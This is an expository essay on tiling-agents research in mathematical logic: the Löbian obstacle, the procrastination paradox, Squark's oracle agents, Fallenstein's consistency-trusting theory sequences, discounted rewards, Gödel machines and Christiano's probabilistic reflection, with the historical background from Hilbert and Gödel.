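In 2014 a LessWrong contributor writing as Squark proposed versions of the method that dropped the deadline. Squark was designing a measure of a program's intelligence based on counting proofs in a formal system. The measure concerned updateless agents, which choose the policy that looks best before they observe anything and then keep to it. Because of the Löbian obstacle, a program that reasoned in the same formal system might score low merely because that system could not prove it trustworthy, and using weaker systems would only bring back the ladder.

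Deadlines suited this project badly because an agent that maximises expected utility needs to prove a useful bound on the utility its actions will bring. If utility depended only on events before tick κ, and the agent knew nothing about κ, it could not prove such a bound.

Squark therefore kept the theory Tκ but changed how the agent uses κ. The agent can ask an oracle whether κ is greater than a given number n, but it cannot inspect the oracle. It may take an action if it has a proof in Tκ of "if κ > n, then this action leads to G" and the oracle has confirmed that κ > n. Otherwise it takes a fallback action. The agent reasons as if κ were an ordinary number and the oracle were truthful, but the designers have built the oracle to always answer yes.

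Nate Soares, Fallenstein's co-author on the button story, first thought that this reduced to the original method. Squark replied that the goal no longer had to contain a time limit. It could be, for instance, that the agent at step m must output m². Soares then guessed that such an agent would fall to the procrastination paradox, and asked to see the button case with pressing as the fallback. "It surely is", Squark answered about the vulnerability, and demonstrated the construction on a goal that avoids it. For the button, it works out as follows. Agent 0 reasons in Tκ:

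1. Agent 1 will either press or wait. If it presses, the goal is achieved.
2. If it waits, it has found a proof that waiting leads to the goal under some condition on κ, and the oracle has confirmed a condition at least as strong.
3. Each successor states its proofs with κ raised by one. So if κ > 0, the axiom lowers κ by one and gives back the original statement.
4. The oracle has confirmed the condition in that statement, so somebody presses.
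5. So if κ > 0, waiting leads to the goal.

Agent 0 queries the oracle on whether κ > 0, gets the answer yes, and waits. Agent 1 uses the same argument shifted by one, so it queries whether κ > 1, and agent m queries whether κ > m. If κ were 3 and the oracle were truthful, agents 0, 1 and 2 would wait, and agent 3 would get the answer no and press the button. Line 5 is therefore true of agents with a truthful oracle, whatever number κ stands for. The actual agents' oracle never answers no, so they wait forever.

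Squark described this version as closer to Herreshoff's descending theories than to the original method, since its agents keep their proof strength but procrastinate. The strength comes from the oracle. Tκ proves "if κ > 0, every Goodstein sequence ends", so any agent in the line can act on Goodstein's theorem by asking whether κ > 0. An agent that needs the strength of T+1,000 can ask whether κ > 999. Tκ itself stays sound and the false information comes from the oracle, whereas Herreshoff's theories prove a false statement about set theory. Squark saw an advantage in not having to pick an arbitrary unprovable statement, as Herreshoff had picked the consistency of ZF.

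Soares asked what the oracle would be in logical terms. An axiom that κ is greater than every number would be contradictory, because κ is itself a number. If the parent could instead prove some condition for each n separately but never for all n together, Squark would have reinvented Herreshoff's sequence. Squark answered that the agent never proves the condition, because its program lets it act once the oracle has confirmed that the condition holds.

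Soares also expected a problem when a parent had to trust that its offspring's oracle was accurate. According to Squark, this problem does not arise as long as an agent modifies itself by reprogramming the same hardware with the same oracle attached. A parent could check a completely new oracle only to a finite level of confidence, and Squark did not claim to have a satisfactory solution for that case.

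#### Goals that can only fail in finite time

Squark did not consider the paradox a severe problem, because it disappears if every failure of the goal shows up after finitely many steps. In the example goal, the agents must output either m² + 1 or 0 at each step m, and after the first 0 they may output anything. The outputs 1, 2, 5, 0 therefore satisfy the goal whatever comes next, while 1, 2, 6 have already failed it.

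To see why this works, suppose the agents failed such a goal. The failure would show by some step N. The agents up to step N have asked the oracle only finitely many questions, so some value of κ is large enough to make yes the true answer to all of them. With that κ, a truthful oracle would give the same answers as the real one, so the agents would act the same way up to step N and fail too. But Tκ has proved that they achieve the goal if κ > 0, and Tκ is sound, so the actual agents do not fail.

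The argument applies to "somebody presses by tick 1,000" but not to "somebody presses at some tick", because no finite amount of waiting rules out a later press. Agents with the oracle may wait until tick 1,000, but one of them will press by then, whereas agents in plain Tκ press at once.

For agents that maximise utility, Squark stated the requirement as semicontinuity. Two histories of the world count as close if they agree for a long time from the start, so the later the first press comes, the closer a history is to one in which nobody ever presses. Semicontinuity requires the history with no press to be worth at least as much as the value that the others approach as the press comes later. An agent breaks this rule if it values every press equally, however late, and assigns zero value to never pressing. I think Squark's remedy is sound, but it excludes a real class of goals, such as wanting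 the crate delivered without caring when.

### Ordinals in place of numbers

Squark's next proposal, which the LessWrong index of posts on *tiling agents* dates to 9 May 2014, tried to remove the agents' belief that the line of successors must end. An agent with the oracle thinks that κ is finite, so it expects some later agent to get the answer no and be unable to build another like itself. Squark let κ stand for an ordinal instead. The new axioms let an agent trust a proof after lowering κ to any smaller ordinal. An agent that had verified that κ was at least ω, the first infinite ordinal, would then know that the line never ends. To know that its successor would also know this, it would have to verify that κ was at least ω + 1. To know that every agent in the line would know it, it would have to verify that κ was at least ω + ω.

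Soares objected that every descending chain of ordinals is finite, so the line of agents could be arbitrarily long but not infinite. Squark replied that the line did not follow a descending chain, because the ordinal stayed fixed while the oracle's questions shifted with each agent.

The proposal failed for another reason, which Squark added at the top of the post when withdrawing it. In line 3 of the button argument, each successor states its proofs with κ raised by one, and the axiom then lowers κ by one to recover the original. This works with natural numbers because every one above zero has a predecessor. But ω has no predecessor, so lowering it gives a finite number, and adding one to that does not give ω back. An agent that does not know whether κ has a predecessor cannot take this step, so the proof fails. The earlier version with natural numbers did not have this problem. One of its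 conditions was missing a piece, but Squark had found and repaired that while answering Soares.

Soares wrote in the same thread that Fallenstein had found a stronger way to use ordinals, and pointed to an unpolished version in "Fallenstein's Monster", Soares's own note from the December 2013 workshop. The original method had to divide a goal into separate time steps. The stronger one could also express a goal such as doing something eventually, where the agent had some time before it must choose a deadline.

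Such a goal could use a clock that counts down through the ordinals, as the theories on the ladder do. A clock that starts at ω + 10 reaches ω after ten ticks, and the agent must then choose a finite number of remaining ticks. Every such clock eventually runs out, so agents that must press the button before then cannot postpone it forever. Soares added that some goals were still hard to express, for reasons closely related to the procrastination paradox.

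## What consistency guarantees and what needs soundness

How far an agent must trust its successor's theory depends on the agent's goal. If the crate must stay undamaged forever, the successor's theory only needs to be consistent. If somebody must eventually press a button, consistency is not enough, because a consistent theory can prove that somebody will press it even if nobody ever does. The goals differ because a finite calculation can refute a false claim that the crate will never be damaged, but not a false claim that somebody will eventually press the button.

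### Which false sentences a consistent theory can prove

Let U be a consistent theory that contains PA. If U proves a Π1 sentence, which has the form "every number passes this mechanical check", then that sentence is true.

1. Suppose it is false. Then some particular number, say 83, fails the check.
2. Checking 83 is a finite calculation that PA can reproduce, so PA proves that 83 fails.
3. U contains PA, so U proves this too.
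4. But U also proves that every number passes, so U is inconsistent, contrary to what we assumed.

If U is consistent, any Π1 sentence it proves is true, even if the proof uses false axioms at every step. The converse also holds, since an inconsistent theory proves everything, including false Π1 sentences such as "every number is even". So a theory that contains PA is consistent exactly when all the Π1 sentences it proves are true.

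The argument fails for Σ1 sentences. If "some number passes this check" is false, PA can prove that each particular number fails it, but no finite collection of these results contradicts the sentence. This is how PA can remain consistent when the false Σ1 sentence "PA proves 0 = 1" is added as an axiom.

Suppose an agent that reasons in this theory has to get the crate past a gate. The gate's computer checks one string of symbols per tick and opens the gate when it finds a PA proof of 0 = 1. The agent could instead take a long road around the gate. But it can prove that the gate will open at some tick, so if it doesn't care when the crate gets through, its criterion of action permits it to wait, and it may wait forever.

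The same agent makes no mistakes about other aspects of the gate. It cannot prove that the gate will open within a billion ticks, because a finite calculation shows that it won't. If the gate will fall on the crate, the agent cannot prove that it never will, because that claim is a Π1 sentence.

PA alone proves every Π1 sentence that the agent can prove by adding the false axiom.

1. Then PA alone proves "if φ is false, PA is consistent".
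2. PA also proves "if φ is false, PA refutes φ", because a false Π1 sentence has a counterexample that PA can check.
3. Now add "φ is false" to PA as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves that PA is consistent and already refutes φ, so it proves that adding the axiom causes no contradiction. It has therefore proved its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged theory is inconsistent. So PA alone proves φ.

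A theory is *1-consistent* if it proves no false Σ1 sentence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, this is a special case of ω-consistency, the condition Gödel used in 1931. 1-consistency is stronger than consistency and weaker than soundness.

### Hilbert and Gödel on consistency

The mathematician David Hilbert wanted consistency proofs to put mathematics beyond doubt. Glasman (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of the Consistency Programme*, traces the idea to Hilbert's address in Paris in August 1900. Hilbert said there that the most important question about a set of axioms is whether a finite number of logical steps from them could ever lead to a contradiction. According to Raatikainen (2003), Hilbert thought in 1900 and 1904 that consistency guaranteed that the sets of natural and real numbers exist.

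By 1921 Hilbert had a definite programme. Mathematicians would write all of mathematics as a formal system and then prove it consistent by "finitary" methods, meaning elementary reasoning about strings of symbols. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert’s Program* quotes Hilbert's former student Hermann Weyl, who objected in 1925 that Hilbert wanted to "secure not truth, but the consistency of analysis". Why should the absence of contradictions make anyone believe the theorems?

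Hilbert later gave a partial answer in *On the infinite* (1926), which separates finitary statements, which have a meaning of their own, from "ideal" ones, which mathematicians add so that the ordinary laws of logic apply everywhere. His example uses the largest prime then known, a 39-digit number p. Euclid's method shows that there is another prime between p + 1 and p! + 1, where p! is the product of all the numbers from 1 to p. This statement is finitary because "there is" only abbreviates a very long list of alternatives. Dropping the upper limit gives "there is a prime greater than p", which is a weaker statement, but Hilbert considered the change a leap into the infinite. For an agent, the upper limit is a deadline, and dropping it turns "somebody presses by tick 1,000" into "somebody presses at some tick".

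According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in the second half of the 1920s Hilbert wanted a proof not only of consistency but also that ideal reasoning never leads to a false finitary statement. Consistency is enough to guarantee the truth of Π1 theorems, which are general statements such as "a + b = b + a for all a and b". Notes from the University of Birmingham credit Hilbert with the observation that if such a theorem were false, its negation would be provable too. So Weyl's objection holds for ideal statements in general, but not for Π1 sentences.

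Hilbert's own method would have given more than that. As Kripke (2021) describes it in *The Collapse of the Hilbert Program*, the method was meant to replace "some number has property A" with the statement that a particular term has property A, where the term stands for a number with that property if there is one. A proof contains only finitely many of these terms. They are all set to 0 at first, and if any line of the proof then comes out false, a fixed procedure changes their values. Hilbert's school expected this to end after finitely many changes, with every line true.

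If Hilbert's method worked, a proof that somebody presses the button would yield a specific tick at which somebody presses it. The system would then be 1-consistent, not just consistent, and Kripke points out that most accounts of Hilbert's programme mention only weaker results. He also shows that a contradiction would follow if the system could prove that the method always works. Unlike Gödel's argument, his arises directly from Hilbert's method.

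Gödel had to deal with the gap between consistency and the truth of Σ1 sentences in his 1931 paper on the first incompleteness theorem. He constructed a sentence G that a theory proves equivalent to "this theory does not prove G", and showed that the theory neither proves nor refutes G.

Consistency is enough for the first half, that the theory does not prove G. If it did, the proof could be checked within the theory, which would then also prove "this theory proves G", and that is equivalent to the negation of G. If the theory refutes G, it proves that some number codes a proof of G, although by the first half no number does. A consistent theory can prove a false Σ1 sentence like this one, so Gödel assumed that the theory was ω-consistent. Zach notes in *Kurt Gödel, ‘Über formal unentscheidbare Sätze der Principia mathematica und verwandter Systeme’* that such undecidable sentences show that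 ω-inconsistent systems are possible. Adding the negation of G as an axiom produces a theory that is consistent but ω-inconsistent.

In 1936, J. Barkley Rosser removed the stronger assumption from the incompleteness theorem. His sentence R amounts to "for every proof of R, there is a proof of the negation of R with a smaller code number". Suppose a consistent theory refuted R by a proof with code number m. The theory could then prove, by checking each number up to m, that none of them codes a proof of R. Any proof of R would therefore have a code number larger than m, and the proof with code number m would be the smaller one that R requires. The theory would then prove R as well, a contradiction. Rosser replaced an unlimited search with one that stops at m, much as a deadline limits how long an agent can wait. Even so, a consistent theory can still prove other false Σ1 sentences.

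### Matching the theory to the goal

How this applies to an agent depends on the logical form of its goal. Fallenstein gives "do not destroy the world" as an example of a Π1 goal. This assumes that a bounded calculation can determine whether the world has survived up to a given time, which is true if the world is computable and only a limited amount of computation can happen before that time. The goal then has the form "for every t, the world still exists at time t", and each case can be checked mechanically.

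The successor proves a sentence of the form "if I do b, then G", not G itself. Whether the successor does b at a particular tick can also be checked mechanically, so if G is Π1, the whole sentence is too. The agent therefore needs to trust its successor's theory only for Π1 sentences, and for that it needs to prove only that the theory is consistent.

Other goals combine "every" and "some". A Π2 sentence has the form "for every number x, there is a number y such that this check succeeds". A Σ2 sentence reverses the order, "there is a number x such that, for every number y, this check succeeds". The table below assumes that a computer can check what happens at any given tick. The last column refers to sequences of theories that a computer can list.

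| Goal | Form | What the successor's theory needs | Can each theory in an endless sequence prove this about the next, and all of them meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The crate arrives by tick 1,000 | Finite check | Consistency | Yes |
| The crate is undamaged at every tick | Π1 | Consistency | Yes |
| Somebody presses the button at some tick | Σ1 | 1-consistency | No |
| Every order leaves the warehouse eventually | Π2 | 1-consistency | No |
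| From some tick on, the crate stays in the warehouse | Σ2 | No false Σ2 theorems | No |

The Π2 goal requires no stronger assumption than the button goal. If a 1-consistent theory proves that every order eventually leaves, it also proves this for each particular order. Each of these statements is Σ1, and a 1-consistent theory proves only true Σ1 sentences, so every order does eventually leave.

The Σ2 goal needs more than 1-consistency. If we add the false Σ2 axiom "PA proves a false Σ1 sentence" to PA, the resulting theory is still 1-consistent. An agent with this theory would never wrongly expect somebody to press the button, but it might wrongly conclude that the crate will eventually come to rest for good.

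The "no" entries follow from the proof of the Procrastination Theorem. When proof searches are limited, the proof uses trust only for the Σ1 sentence "a later agent presses". An endless sequence in which each theory proves the next one 1-consistent therefore leads to the same false conclusion, and none of the theories is 1-consistent. Trust about Π2 or Σ2 sentences includes trust about Σ1 sentences, so it fails in the same way.

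A small change of wording can change a goal's form. "The crate is undamaged at every tick" is Π1, but "any damage to the crate gets repaired" is Π2 unless it sets a time limit for repairs. A designer who makes a safety goal more forgiving by allowing repairs can therefore lose the guarantee that consistency provides.

### A sequence that trusts only consistency

Fallenstein's note from the December 2013 workshop, which describes joint work with Christiano, gives the sequence behind the "yes" in the Π1 row. Let ZFC be ZF with the axiom of choice added, and let ψ(n) be the sentence "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC". The theory Sₙ consists of PA and one further axiom:

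ψ(n) → Sₙ₊₁ is consistent.

The condition works as in Herreshoff's sequence, so if ZFC is consistent, each Sₙ proves that Sₙ₊₁ is consistent.

Fallenstein shows that if ZFC is consistent, every Sₙ is too, using the short argument already given for Herreshoff's theories with consistency in place of soundness. If 3 were the smallest number coding a contradiction in ZFC, S₃ would amount to PA, S₂ to PA plus the consistency of PA, and so on to S₀. ZFC proves that all such theories are consistent, and the rest of the argument is unchanged.

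Soundness takes one more step. The only axiom of Sₙ outside PA states, under a condition, that Sₙ₊₁ is consistent. We have just shown that Sₙ₊₁ is consistent, so the axiom is true. This step doesn't work for Herreshoff's theories, because their axioms state that whatever the next theory proves is true, which doesn't follow from the next theory's consistency.

Herreshoff's theories prove that ZF is inconsistent, but the S-theories don't prove the same of ZFC. The earlier argument added "ZF is consistent" to every theory and showed that each enlarged theory then trusted the next. To repeat it with "ZFC is consistent" added to each Sₙ, we would need the enlarged Sₙ to prove that the enlarged Sₙ₊₁ is consistent. If the enlarged Sₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, the original Sₙ₊₁ would prove that ZFC is inconsistent. But that is a Σ1 sentence, and the enlarged Sₙ proves only that the original Sₙ₊₁ is consistent,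 so it cannot conclude that the sentence is true or derive a contradiction.

#### How the agents use it

Suppose A1 reasons in S₀ and wants to build A0, which reasons in S₁. Both want the crate to stay undamaged at every tick. A0 will do b only after proving in S₁ that the crate stays undamaged if it does b. A1 can then reason as follows.

1. Suppose A0 has proved this sentence but the sentence is false.
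2. Then A0 does b and the crate is damaged at some tick.
3. PA can check both facts, so S₁ proves that the sentence is false.
4. S₁ then proves both the sentence and its negation. But S₁ is consistent, so this cannot happen.
5. So whatever A0 proves about the safety of its actions is true.

A1 needs to know only that S₁ is consistent, which S₀ proves. A0 can build a successor in S₂ by the same argument, and since there is no last theory, the sequence of successors can continue forever. Unlike the agents that use Tκ, these agents have no deadline in their goal. Their theories are also sound.

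They can also delegate a task with a fixed deadline. Suppose the crate must arrive by tick 1,000 on the truck that only A0 can drive. Whether it arrives by then can be checked in finitely many steps, so A1 can rely on A0's proof that driving will achieve it. A1 still has to show that A0 will act at all. In Tκ, A1 could not rely on A0's proof, because it had to allow for κ = 0.

Each hand-over still loses some theorems. The axiom of Sₙ₊₁ is a Π1 sentence, and Sₙ can trust Sₙ₊₁ for those, so Sₙ proves everything that Sₙ₊₁ proves. It also proves that Sₙ₊₁ is consistent, which Sₙ₊₁ cannot prove about itself. Fallenstein argues that the loss must stop by another measure of a theory's strength, its proof-theoretic ordinal. These ordinals cannot increase along the sequence, and no sequence of ordinals can decrease forever, so from some point on they stay the same. Fallenstein conjectured that they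 equal the ordinal of PA throughout, but had not had time to check.

The agents can therefore prove much less mathematics than Herreshoff's. Adding true Π1 sentences to PA is not enough to prove Goodstein's theorem, so none of the S-theories proves it. An agent moving crates would seldom need that theorem, but the S-theories also cannot prove any other Π2 sentence that PA plus true Π1 sentences cannot prove.

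Fallenstein also describes a version that does not depend on ZFC. It requires that n not code a contradiction in S₀, the sequence's own first theory. If S₀ were inconsistent, the first contradiction would have some code number N, and S_N would amount to PA. S₀ would then be PA with N successive consistency statements added. So anyone who believes that all such finite extensions of PA are consistent should believe the same of this version.

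### Rewards that count for less over time

The goals discussed so far are either achieved or not. Fallenstein and Soares extended the method to agents that compare expected rewards. Their agent has a fallback action that its designers consider acceptable, such as doing nothing. Another component, which nobody fully trusts, can suggest a different action along with a proof that it is at least as good as the fallback. The agent takes the suggested action only if the proof is correct.

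Let u(t) be the expected reward at tick t if the agent takes the suggested action, and v(t) the expected reward if it takes the fallback. All rewards are between 0 and 1. Each tick has a positive weight γ(t), and the weights add up to a finite total c, so rewards in the distant future count for little. The agent needs a proof of

γ(0)u(0) + γ(1)u(1) + γ(2)u(2) + … ≥ γ(0)v(0) + γ(1)v(1) + γ(2)v(2) + …

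Both sums are infinite, so this doesn't look like a claim that a finite calculation could refute. Fallenstein and Soares replace it with an equivalent statement about finite sums. For every T and every T′,

γ(0)u(0) + … + γ(T)u(T) + [γ(T+1) + γ(T+2) + …] ≥ γ(0)v(0) + … + γ(T′)v(T′).

The left side is an upper bound on the suggested action's value. It counts the action's rewards up to tick T and assumes the maximum reward of 1 at every later tick. The right side is a lower bound on the fallback's value, since it counts the fallback's rewards up to tick T′ and assumes a reward of 0 afterwards.

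If the first inequality holds, so does the second, because the left side only gets larger and the right side only gets smaller. Conversely, suppose the second inequality holds for every T and T′. As T grows, the part in brackets shrinks to zero, so the left side approaches the full value of the suggested action. As T′ grows, the right side approaches the full value of the fallback. The first inequality therefore holds too.

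The sum in brackets is infinite, but it equals c minus the sum of the weights up to T. If the rewards, the weights and c are rational numbers that a computer can calculate, each case of the second inequality is a finite calculation. The comparison is then a Π1 sentence, so an agent in Sₙ can trust a successor in Sₙ₊₁ that has proved it.

#### A case with halving weights

Let the weights be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so c = 1. The agent receives a reward of 1 at every tick from when somebody presses the button, and 0 before that. Its fallback is to press at tick 2, which is worth 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/4. The other component suggests leaving the button to a successor. One possible successor presses at tick 1, which is worth 1/2, and another never presses. The table uses the same last tick for both sides of the inequality.

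| Last tick counted | Most the suggestion can be worth if the successor presses at tick 1 | Most it can be worth if the successor never presses | Least the fallback can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/16 | 3/16 |

The first successor passes at every tick, because the fallback's value never exceeds 1/4. The second fails at tick 3, where its value is 1/16 and the fallback's is 3/16. PA can carry out this calculation, so no consistent theory that contains PA proves that the second successor is at least as good as the fallback.

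An agent that hands over to a successor also has to check the successor's fallback. Suppose A0 acts only when it has proved that its action is at least as good as its own fallback, and A1 has proved that A0's fallback is at least as good as A1's. Then building A0 is at least as good as A1's fallback. Here A1 could give A0 the same fallback, which is to press at tick 2. Fallenstein and Soares outline this result for discounted rewards but omit the details of the proof.

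The method depends on the choice of fallback. If the fallback is to do nothing, it is worth 0, and a successor that never presses passes the test. If the fallback is to press at tick 0, it is worth 1, and any successor that presses later fails.

The agent's use of "at least as good" instead of "better" also matters. If one infinite sum is strictly larger than another, a finite calculation can eventually confirm it, so "better" is a Σ1 sentence. A consistent but unsound theory could therefore prove that a successor is better when it is only equally good. To insist on a real improvement, the agent could require a fixed margin, since "better by at least 1/100", for example, is again a Π1 sentence.

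Discounting makes the button problem manageable by changing the goal so that the agent cares when somebody presses. The later the press, the closer its value comes to that of never pressing, which meets Squark's requirement of semicontinuity. But with weights that halve each tick, all the ticks after tick 19 together count for less than a millionth of the total. Weights that fall more slowly would make the agent more patient, but they must still add up to a finite total, so the agent cannot value all ticks equally.

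### Whether false beliefs can be harmless

A defender of Herreshoff's theories could reply that an unsound theory does no harm if its false theorems never affect what the agent does. Those theories prove that ZF is inconsistent, but few decisions about crates depend on set theory. The designers could keep the agent away from computers that search for contradictions.

This reply is correct for agents that use Herreshoff's theories and act only on proofs of Π1 sentences, such as "if I do b, the crate is undamaged at every tick". The theories are consistent, so every Π1 sentence they prove is true, even if the proof uses the false belief about ZF. Fallenstein's theories are sound, so an agent that uses them can also act on Σ1 sentences that it has proved itself.

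The reply fails as a general defence because it does not cover the button case. There, the agent falsely believes that a later agent will press the button. This belief concerns the agent's own goal and causes it to wait. The designers cannot solve the problem by keeping certain devices away from the agent, since the case involves only a button and a line of successors. They also cannot remove the belief while leaving the rest of the trust in place, because the agent derives the belief from its trust in its successor's Σ1 theorems.

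Testing the agent's predictions would not reveal the error, because the agent correctly predicts that nobody will press within any period the designers name.

A fixed deadline solves the problem. If somebody must press by tick 1,000, Herreshoff's agents wait until tick 1,000, and then the agent whose turn it is presses, because it cannot prove that anyone else will press in time. But the designers have to choose the number. If they require only a proof that *some* deadline exists by which somebody presses, they are back to the original Σ1 sentence, which Herreshoff's agents can prove while they wait forever.

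## Whether the paradox depends on formal proof, 2013 to 2015

Real AI systems do not wait for a proof before they act. Several people on LessWrong therefore objected in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox might arise only in models where agents do. Later work partly answered this objection by showing that agents that use probabilities or consult an idealised oracle can also put off pressing the button forever.

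### The objection from practice

The most detailed criticism came from a graduate student who worked on machine learning and program verification. The student argued that people predict their own behaviour fairly well despite Löb's theorem, and asked why the theorem should be a problem for an AI. Engineers also routinely prove facts about particular programs, even though no single method can do this for every program.

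An AI could stick to changes that are easy to check. It might sort the possible states of the world into finitely many groups and draw an arrow from one group to another wherever the new program could take some state in the first to some state in the second. A computer can search the whole diagram, and if no chain of arrows leads to a disaster, the new program won't lead to one either.

Another critic pointed to the Chinese economy, which continues to improve itself and, in the critic's view, has kept its "goal" of growth without any theorem.

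The student had suggested that an AI accept a change only if it comes with a proof of safety, which is the rule the tiling work starts from. A participant in MIRI's April 2013 workshop replied that the obstacle has nothing to do with the lack of a general method for checking programs. The student trusted the rule because a provably safe change is safe, and the AI needs the same inference when its successor follows the rule. One can check the next successor in detail, but not the millionth, since the 999,999th will design it using ideas that neither the programmers nor the first AI understand.

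The participant conceded that ordinary human reasoning does not run into Löb's theorem, but doubted that such reasoning is reliable enough. If an emulated human brain tried to make billions of small changes to itself without altering its values, the participant expected it either to go wrong or to reject most of the changes for lack of confidence, unless it used formal proofs. The student still wanted a concrete example, since experience with verification suggested otherwise. The participant could offer only simple models, because nobody knew how to write down any realistic self-improving AI.

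Christiano defended the problem more modestly. He agreed that others had overstated the importance of his own contribution, but thought no known formal framework captured the reasoning "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality". Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper does not claim that the difficulty will block AI development, or that its formalism would suit a real AI.

MIRI's position remained unclear. In 2016, the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy published comments by a reviewer who took MIRI to believe that obstructions to proof would also obstruct robust practical reasoners. MIRI replied that this did not quite capture its view.

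Whether the difficulties depend on formal proof is a mathematical question. It has clearer answers than the question of whether they will arise in practice, which depends on what future systems are like.

### An agent with a suggester and a fallback

Fallenstein and Soares conceded that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but thought it a natural one for reasoning about source code. They also wanted to treat the agent as part of its environment. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a well-known model of an ideal agent, assumes that its later versions will choose well. In the framework that Fallenstein and Soares adapted from Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, a later version is part of the world, and the agent has to establish that this version will do so.

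The basic model, without discounting, has an agent that makes one observation o and takes one action a. EU(o, a) is the expected utility of the action, a number between 0 and 1. The agent never has to calculate it and needs only its definition in the language of set theory. As in the discounted version, an untrusted component, here called the suggester, may propose an action together with a proof, in a theory T, of

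EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, the fallback action).

Without a correct proof, the agent takes its fallback. As long as the theorems of T are true, a bad suggester cannot make the agent do worse than its fallback.

An action also determines the agent's program at the next step, so rewriting the program and keeping it are both ordinary actions. To approve a rewrite, the agent combines three claims.

1. The value of the rewrite is the average value of what the new version will do, taken over its possible observations. (The full formula adds a term for the chance that something interferes with the machine, so that the new version never gets to observe and act as usual.)
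2. If the new version always took its own fallback action, the result would be at least as good as the old fallback.
3. Whatever the new version does is at least as good as its own fallback.

Together these imply that the rewrite is at least as good as the old fallback. Lines 1 and 2 are assumptions about the environment. Line 3 holds because the new version departs from its fallback only when it has a proof that doing so is no worse, but to use that fact the agent must trust the new version's theory. If both versions use T, the Löbian obstacle returns. By Löb's theorem, a theory that trusted itself about line 3 would also prove that *every* action, however bad, is at least as good as the new fallback.

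#### The button in this model

In the button case there is one possible observation and there are two actions. Pressing is worth 1 and is also the fallback. Waiting leaves the program unchanged, so it is worth whatever the same agent's next choice is worth. Suppose that T trusts itself. The suggester can then propose waiting, with this proof:

1. At the next tick the agent will either press or wait.
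2. If it presses, the result is worth 1.
3. If it waits, it has a proof that waiting is worth at least 1, and T's theorems are true.
4. So waiting now is worth 1, which is as good as pressing.

The proof succeeds at every time step. If the agent always waits, the definition of its utility is circular, because the value of waiting at one step equals the value of waiting at the next. Every number from 0 to 1 satisfies that equation. An agent that trusts its successors takes the value to be 1, even though none of them ever presses the button.

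Now let T be ZFC, which has no axiom that whatever ZFC proves is true. Line 3 fails, so the suggester's proof no longer works, and the agent takes its fallback action and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the procrastination paradox. The missing axiom would let the agent approve a harmless rewrite, but also an endless delay, because both approvals rely on a later version's proofs. A good solution to the obstacle must allow the rewrite but not the delay.

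The obstacle helps only because the fallback is to press. If the fallback were to wait, an agent without a proof would wait, and the button would be pressed only if the suggester proposed pressing it. The proof for that proposal would be easy, since no action is worth more than 1.

### Gödel machines

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which he described in papers including one from 2009, is a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite is better than continuing without it. Fallenstein and Soares treat it as a suggester-verifier agent whose fallback is to remain a Gödel machine. Their first criticism is that the Löbian obstacle limits the machine to approving successors with weaker theories.

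Their other criticism is that the machine cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better than its fallback of carrying on, which it must do before rewriting itself. If its theory is inconsistent and it carries on, its suggester might happen to propose the best possible policy, with a proof that exploits the contradiction, and the machine would accept it. The machine cannot rule this out because it cannot prove its theory consistent.

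The argument is less general than Fallenstein and Soares suggest. If the crate is in a burning warehouse, even the best possible policy may come too late after another tick. The machine can then prove that moving the crate now is better, whatever it might accept later. It might also be able to inspect its suggester and prove that the suggester will not propose the lucky policy. But many useful rewrites could be delayed a tick with little harm, and for those the criticism is serious.

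### Probabilities in place of proofs

Christiano's approach gives each sentence a probability instead of sorting sentences into proved and unproved. He brought the idea to a workshop with Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz. According to *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, the group spent the week showing that one version after another failed, then found one that looked workable on the day after the workshop was supposed to end. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem, because a language can have a symbol P for probability that applies even to sentences about P.

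The probabilities must be coherent, which means that they respect logic. Theorems of the underlying theory have probability 1, for example, and a sentence is never more probable than one it implies. They must also obey a reflection principle, for all fractions a and b:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

So whenever the probability of φ lies strictly between two bounds, it is certain, according to P, that it does. A second form follows from the first:

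if P("a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b") > 0, then a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b.

If P(φ) were outside the range from a to b, the first form would make it certain that P(φ) was outside, so the sentence placing it inside would have probability 0. Any such sentence with positive probability must therefore be true, which one reader found the strangest part of the proposal.

Let W be the sentence "you assign me a probability less than 30%". If P(W) were 0.2, reflection would make it certain that P(W) is below 0.3, so W would have probability 1 instead of 0.2. If P(W) were 0.4, it would be certain that P(W) is above 0.3, so W would have probability 0. So P(W) is exactly 0.3.

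P cannot assign probability 1 to that exact value, because W would then have probability 0. It assigns probability 1 only to P(W) lying between 0.2999 and 0.3001, or within any narrower range around 0.3. It assigns probability 0.3 to P(W) being slightly below 0.3. P can therefore give its own values to any precision, but not always exactly.

A fixed-point theorem shows that such a P exists, but gives no way to calculate it. The draft initially stated its main theorem in a trivial form, because the reflection principle covered only sentences that do not mention P. A reader noticed this, but the proof already covered the language that includes P, so only the statement needed correcting. Yudkowsky warned that the Löbian obstacle was not yet resolved, because nobody had shown how a self-modifying agent would use P.

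According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically, but he did not show that such agents tile.

### How a probabilistic agent postpones

Fallenstein's *Procrastination in Probabilistic Logic* (2014) showed that Christiano's system is also subject to the procrastination paradox. Fallenstein and Soares say that the system fails in almost the same way as proof-based systems. The argument below is a reconstruction from the reflection principle and may differ from Fallenstein's own.

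Let the agents be less demanding than before. Each one waits if it is at least 99% sure that a later agent will press. With Later(n) again standing for "some agent after agent n presses", the rule is:

agent n presses exactly when P(Later(n)) < 0.99.

The diagonal lemma again supplies a formula for which the underlying theory proves this rule.

1. Suppose agent n presses. Then P(Later(n)) < 0.99, so "no agent after agent n presses" has positive probability.
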